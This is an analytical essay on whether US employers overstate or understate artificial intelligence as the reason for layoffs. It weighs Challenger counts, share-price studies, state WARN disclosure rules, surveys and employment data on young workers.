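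Causes can also combine. If poor sales alone would have led the software company to cut 150 jobs, and AI allowed it to cut 200, then AI accounts for 50 of them. Challenger would still count all 200 under AI if it took AI to be the main stated reason. It is also possible that either cause alone would have led to all 200 cuts, so removing only one would not have saved any jobs.

The Challenger table supports only the claim that employers named a reason.

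### The argument that employers overstate AI

Several economists suspect that employers name AI too often. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most large job cuts have more than one cause, so managers can choose which one to name.
2. Investors think better of a company that cuts jobs because of AI than of one that has weak sales or hired too many people.
3. Managers know this and choose their explanation partly to please investors.
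4. Employers therefore attribute some cuts to AI that they made mainly for other reasons.

Managers can choose which reason to give, since the cuts at UPS, Amazon and Dow each had several plausible causes. Andy Challenger supported the point about investors when Challenger, Gray & Christmas published the January figures, saying of AI that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". But he was referring to any company that mentions AI, and investors may like a company's AI plans without liking its layoffs.

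The forecasting firm Oxford Economics had made the argument four weeks earlier, in a briefing it summarised as *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026). It suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", possibly to hide weak demand or past over-hiring, according to Lichtenberg's *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared* that the firm thought the number of AI-attributed cuts was more likely too high than too low.

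Gimbel, of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, told Fortune (2026) that blaming AI lets chief executives avoid telling investors they have struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain government policy. Employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in 2025 and fewer than 8,000 to tariffs. Economists found that gap hard to believe, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI-washing' job cuts*, and one called it implausible that such a new technology had already eliminated so many jobs. But the gap is weak evidence of AI washing, because an employer that tariffs hurt only indirectly might honestly blame weak demand.

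Ernie Tedeschi, a former White House economist, told Axios that companies were under pressure to show investors and boards that they were adopting AI. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, advised people to read past the headline. In Lichtenberg's article, he said companies that blame AI for job cuts often write only that they expect AI to do the work, and that they write this because they think investors want to hear it. Dow's announcement fits his description fairly well.

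These are informed opinions about motives, and none includes an estimate of how many cuts employers wrongly attributed to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells the technology, told an interviewer in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" and also "some real displacement". He said he did not know the exact percentage.

### Share prices after layoff announcements

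The claim about investors is easier to test, because researchers can check how a company's share price moved after it announced layoffs. Farber and Hallock (2008) did this in *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* for 4,273 announcements by large US companies between 1970 and 1999.

The researchers first estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, using trading days well before the announcement. They then calculated the excess return by subtracting the expected return from the actual return over three days around the announcement. For example, if a share normally moves one-for-one with the market but falls by 1% while the market rises by 1%, its excess return is −2%.

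Over the whole period, share prices fell slightly on average, with an excess return of −0.3%. The average fall shrank from 0.6% in the 1970s to almost nothing in the 1990s. Farber and Hallock also recorded the reason each company gave. The table leaves out announcements where the company gave another reason or none.

| Stated reason | Share of announcements, 1970s | Average excess return, 1970s | Share of announcements, 1990s | Average excess return, 1990s |
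|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demand slump | 47% | −0.86% | 31% | −0.41% |
| Reorganisation | 9% | −0.11% | 24% | +0.20% |
| Cost issues | 14% | −0.87% | 22% | +0.29% |
| Plant closing | 8% | −0.04% | 8% | −1.50% |

Over the three decades, shares did about half a percentage point better when a company cited reorganisation than when it cited a slump in demand, after adjusting for the decade and for other company news at the time. For a company worth $10 billion, the difference is about $50 million, which could tempt managers to call a layoff a reorganisation.

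But a company with falling sales might not have gained that $50 million by giving a different reason. Companies that blamed a slump in demand usually had one, and investors may have been reacting to the slump itself. The stated reason was also a poor predictor of any one company's share returns, since stated reasons, the decade and other news together explained only about 1% of the variation.

Companies blamed weak demand less often over the period, but this change explained almost none of the improvement in share-price reactions. Investors had become less negative about layoffs for reasons the study could not identify. Their attitude may have changed again since 1999, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

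Recent studies have found little sign that investors reward layoffs linked to AI. Goldman Sachs found that most of the increase in layoff announcements in 2025 came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as automation-driven restructuring. Clifford reported that these companies' shares fell by 2% on average.

Goldman's analysts suspected that investors did not believe companies' explanations for layoffs. Debt, interest costs and capital spending had grown faster at companies that had recently announced layoffs than at others in their industries, and profits had grown more slowly. This is some of the best evidence for the argument that employers hide financial problems, since it comes from company accounts. But it covers layoffs in general, and the higher capital spending could be for AI.

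Results from 2026 are similar. CNBC found that shares had fallen at 56% of 23 large companies after they announced AI-linked layoffs, by an average of 25%, according to TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026). Such a large fall probably reflects the companies' wider troubles more than the layoffs. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies technology and business, wrote that he and his colleagues found an average reaction close to zero in their study of US public companies.

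The Financial Times found that fewer than half of AI-related layoff announcements in the year to August 2026 led to a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. But many were software companies, and investors had been selling software shares that year because they feared competition from AI. Those shares might have done badly even without layoffs.

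Investors therefore do not seem to reward AI-linked layoffs reliably. But the argument could still hold if they react less badly to AI than they would to the real reason. For example, a company whose shares fell 2% after it cited AI would still have benefited if admitting to weak sales would have caused a 5% fall. Researchers cannot observe how investors would have reacted to a different explanation for the same layoff, so they would have to compare very similar companies that gave different reasons. None of the recent studies does this.

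Managers may also expect their company's share price to rise when they announce job cuts, though it usually doesn't. Shares in the financial technology company Block jumped after it cut 4,000 workers in February 2026, when its co-founder Jack Dorsey said a much smaller team could do more with the company's own tools. Other executives may expect the same result because they remember Block better than the companies whose shares fell.

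If employers cite AI to raise their share prices, they might stop once it no longer works. Cappelli described how companies once announced "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out, because layoff news raised their share prices. Investors eventually noticed, and the announcements stopped having that effect. Employers were still attributing large numbers of cuts to AI in November 2026, after months of mostly disappointing share-price results. They may have been slow to learn, or many of them may have been sincere.

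Amazon also fits the argument poorly, because its chief executive had an easy opportunity to credit AI for the October 2025 cuts and didn't take it. Some employers probably have replaced workers with AI. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Financial Times that boards were ordering managers to automate large numbers of customer-service jobs, and she believed the cuts had already begun. Salesforce, for example, had cut 4,000 customer-support positions.

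### The argument that employers understate AI

Employers may avoid giving AI as a reason for job cuts because doing so can upset staff, customers and politicians. A manager who can truthfully describe a cut as restructuring may prefer that description, even if AI was the main reason. Employers can also use AI to reduce the number of people they need without announcing any job cuts.

Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the layoff-software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg in 2025 that there was "real reputational risk" in publicly attributing a layoff to AI. Her company reproduced the remark in *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Her customers are employers making layoffs, so she is well placed to hear their worries, but she did not say how many had changed their explanations.

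Ma's research suggests that the worry is reasonable. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Companies whose employees disliked AI also tended to be less productive. That is only a correlation, but a manager who needs the remaining staff to use AI has a reason not to tell them that it replaced their colleagues.

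Citing AI as the reason for job cuts could also become expensive. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) describes a proposed New York law that would give workers displaced by automation 90 days of continued employment, equivalent pay or retraining. Employers that wilfully broke the law could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The bill had not become law when the article appeared in May 2026, but such a law would give employers a strong reason to attribute job cuts to something else.

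AI may affect jobs most by reducing hiring. Suppose an accounting firm normally replaces the 20 junior staff who leave each year, and AI allows it to replace only five. The firm then has 15 fewer jobs but no layoffs to announce. Companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than other companies did, according to Goldman economist Ronnie Walker (Fortune, 2025). But he found no relationship between exposure to AI and jobs in the economy as a whole.

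Employers can also use AI to replace contractors. If a bank introduces a chatbot and cancels its contract with a call centre, the bank cuts none of its own jobs, but the call centre may lay off staff and truthfully say that it lost a customer. Challenger would probably count those cuts under contract loss rather than AI.

Fear of bad publicity did not stop employers from citing AI for a fifth of all cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. Jobs that employers leave unfilled matter a great deal for judging how AI affects employment, but they are not job cuts, so they do not show that employers gave false reasons for the cuts they announced.

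The number of job cuts attributed to AI may overstate the layoffs AI caused, and it leaves out any reduction in hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, because existing staff could do a little more. But she did not find the big layoff announcements "really that credible".

### Other ways of asking for reasons

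If employers choose their explanations to suit investors, they might answer differently when someone else asks. New York State's WARN notices offer a way to test this. Since March 2025, the state has used them to ask employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

New York's rules cover more layoffs than the federal ones. They apply when a company with at least 50 employees lays off at least 25 workers or a third of the workforce at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. The federal thresholds are 100 employees and 50 workers laid off.

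By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, and National Law Review reported that none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. The companies cited economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation.

National Law Review wrote that this result may mean AI did not contribute to mass layoffs in New York, or that employers did not report that it did. The state did not change the law behind the form, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether to report it if it was only one of several causes.

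Under-reporting probably explains at least part of this. Read literally, the question covers any technology that contributed to a layoff, so it should pick up more cases than Challenger's AI category, which counts only cuts where AI was the main reason. It would be surprising if automation had played no part in any of the layoffs at more than 160 companies.

The result still doesn't contradict Challenger's figures. The New York result counts companies, while Challenger counts jobs, so one very large employer, such as Dow in January, can account for most of the cuts attributed to AI. If the 160 companies were a random sample, finding none that ticked the box would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

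Other states have followed New York. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counted three states with disclosure rules by December 2026. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires employers to make extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. "Causes" is a stricter test than New York's "contributed", so an employer could reasonably give different answers in the two states about the same layoff.

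New York may also require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Both houses of its legislature passed the bill in June, according to Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Annual reports could reveal changes that never lead to a layoff notice, although employers would still be describing their own motives.

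#### The Mass Layoff Statistics

Until 2013, the federal government also collected reasons for layoffs, through a Bureau of Labor Statistics programme called Mass Layoff Statistics. If at least 50 people from one workplace filed claims for unemployment benefits within five weeks and the layoff lasted more than 30 days, officials contacted the employer and asked for the main economic reason.

This method avoided some problems with announcements. It counted people who had lost their jobs, so shrinking through attrition alone, as UPS planned to do, would not have put a company in the count. Officials also asked employers for their reasons directly instead of interpreting press releases. Employers had less reason to try to impress investors because the Bureau did not publish their individual answers.

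But the programme missed small layoffs, and it still relied on employers to report their reasons truthfully. It also allowed only one main reason, so it would have hidden mixed motives much as Challenger's table does. It ended long before employers began to cite AI in large numbers, so it offers no baseline for the January figures.

#### Surveys of executives

Surveys can reach employers that have made no announcement. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta took part in a study of thousands of executives, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026. About 90% said AI had not yet made their companies more productive, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment (Tangermann, 2026, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*).

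These answers suggest that few companies had replaced workers with AI, but they are compatible with tens of thousands of AI-attributed cuts. If the companies that saw an effect included some of the largest employers, they could account for many jobs even though their executives were a small share of those who answered.

The surveyed executives expected AI to reduce their workforces by 0.7% over the next three years. In an economy with about 160 million jobs, that would mean about 1.1 million fewer jobs, or more than 370,000 a year. This is over twice the rate at which employers announced cuts they attributed to AI in 2026. The comparison is rough because the survey also covered executives in Europe, and the reduction could come from slower hiring rather than job cuts.

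In a survey by the consulting firm Gartner (2026), 80% of companies reported reducing their workforces, but these reductions were not linked to higher returns, according to Angelo (2026) in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*. The 80% figure does not contradict the Atlanta Fed study, since a company can cut jobs without thinking that AI affected employment.

Poor returns on AI are also weak evidence of why a company cut jobs. Managers may have expected AI to do the work and been disappointed. Ma and his colleagues found that some companies laid people off to free up money to invest in AI. In those cases, AI was a real reason for the layoffs, whether or not the investment later succeeded.

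### What employment data show

Employment data do not depend on employers' explanations. If AI is replacing many people, employment in occupations whose tasks AI can do should fall relative to employment in other occupations.

The clearest evidence of this concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy.

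Much of the 19% gap could have developed without layoffs, and so without any announcement for Challenger to count. Everyone in this age group turns 26 within four years, so employers have to keep hiring young people to maintain its size. If they hire fewer, employment in the group falls even if nobody loses a job.

Unemployment among new graduates also rose 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The institute thought AI might be partly responsible, because junior employees often do routine research, analysis and writing. Oxford Economics put more weight on the weak economy and the growing number of graduates. These explanations are hard to separate, since a company with weak sales may hire fewer graduates and then use AI to manage without them.

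Studies of the whole workforce show much less effect from AI. The Yale Budget Lab found little difference between AI-exposed and other occupations in wages, job growth or hiring. It found that layoffs in the information sector, which includes media and technology companies, had been rising since December 2025, but it could not link the rise directly to AI. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told the publication Human Resources Director in October that labor data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse", although some people believed this was happening.

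The Irish Times, however, cited a 2026 paper that found that the companies using AI most intensively had hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it. This doesn't necessarily mean AI created the jobs, because growing companies may be quicker to adopt new technology.

Oxford Economics argued that if AI were already replacing people on a large scale, each remaining worker should be producing more and productivity growth should be speeding up. In January 2026 it generally wasn't, although the firm said this could change quickly.

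Productivity growth is a reasonable test of whether AI is replacing people on a large scale, but it cannot show whether employers gave honest reasons in the Challenger data. The cuts attributed to AI in 2025 amount to about one in every 2,900 US jobs. Even if every employer told the truth and AI took over all of that work perfectly, output per worker would have risen by only about 0.03%, far too little to notice in national figures.

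The findings on young workers are national averages, so they cannot show why a particular company cut jobs. If a company lays off 30 junior programmers and blames AI, the 19% gap makes that reason more believable than if the company had blamed AI for laying off 30 roofers. But the company may have cut the jobs because it lost its largest customer that month.

Measures of AI exposure add to the uncertainty because they estimate which tasks in an occupation AI could do, not how a particular employer used it. A company may employ many people in highly exposed jobs without having bought any AI software, and another may have automated a few tasks in an occupation that researchers consider to have low exposure.

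Testing the stated reason for a particular cut would require evidence from the employer, such as which tasks the employees had done, whether software was doing those tasks before the layoffs, and whether the company later hired other people to do them. Comparing the company with similar ones that had the same fall in sales but did not use AI would help estimate how many jobs would have been cut anyway.
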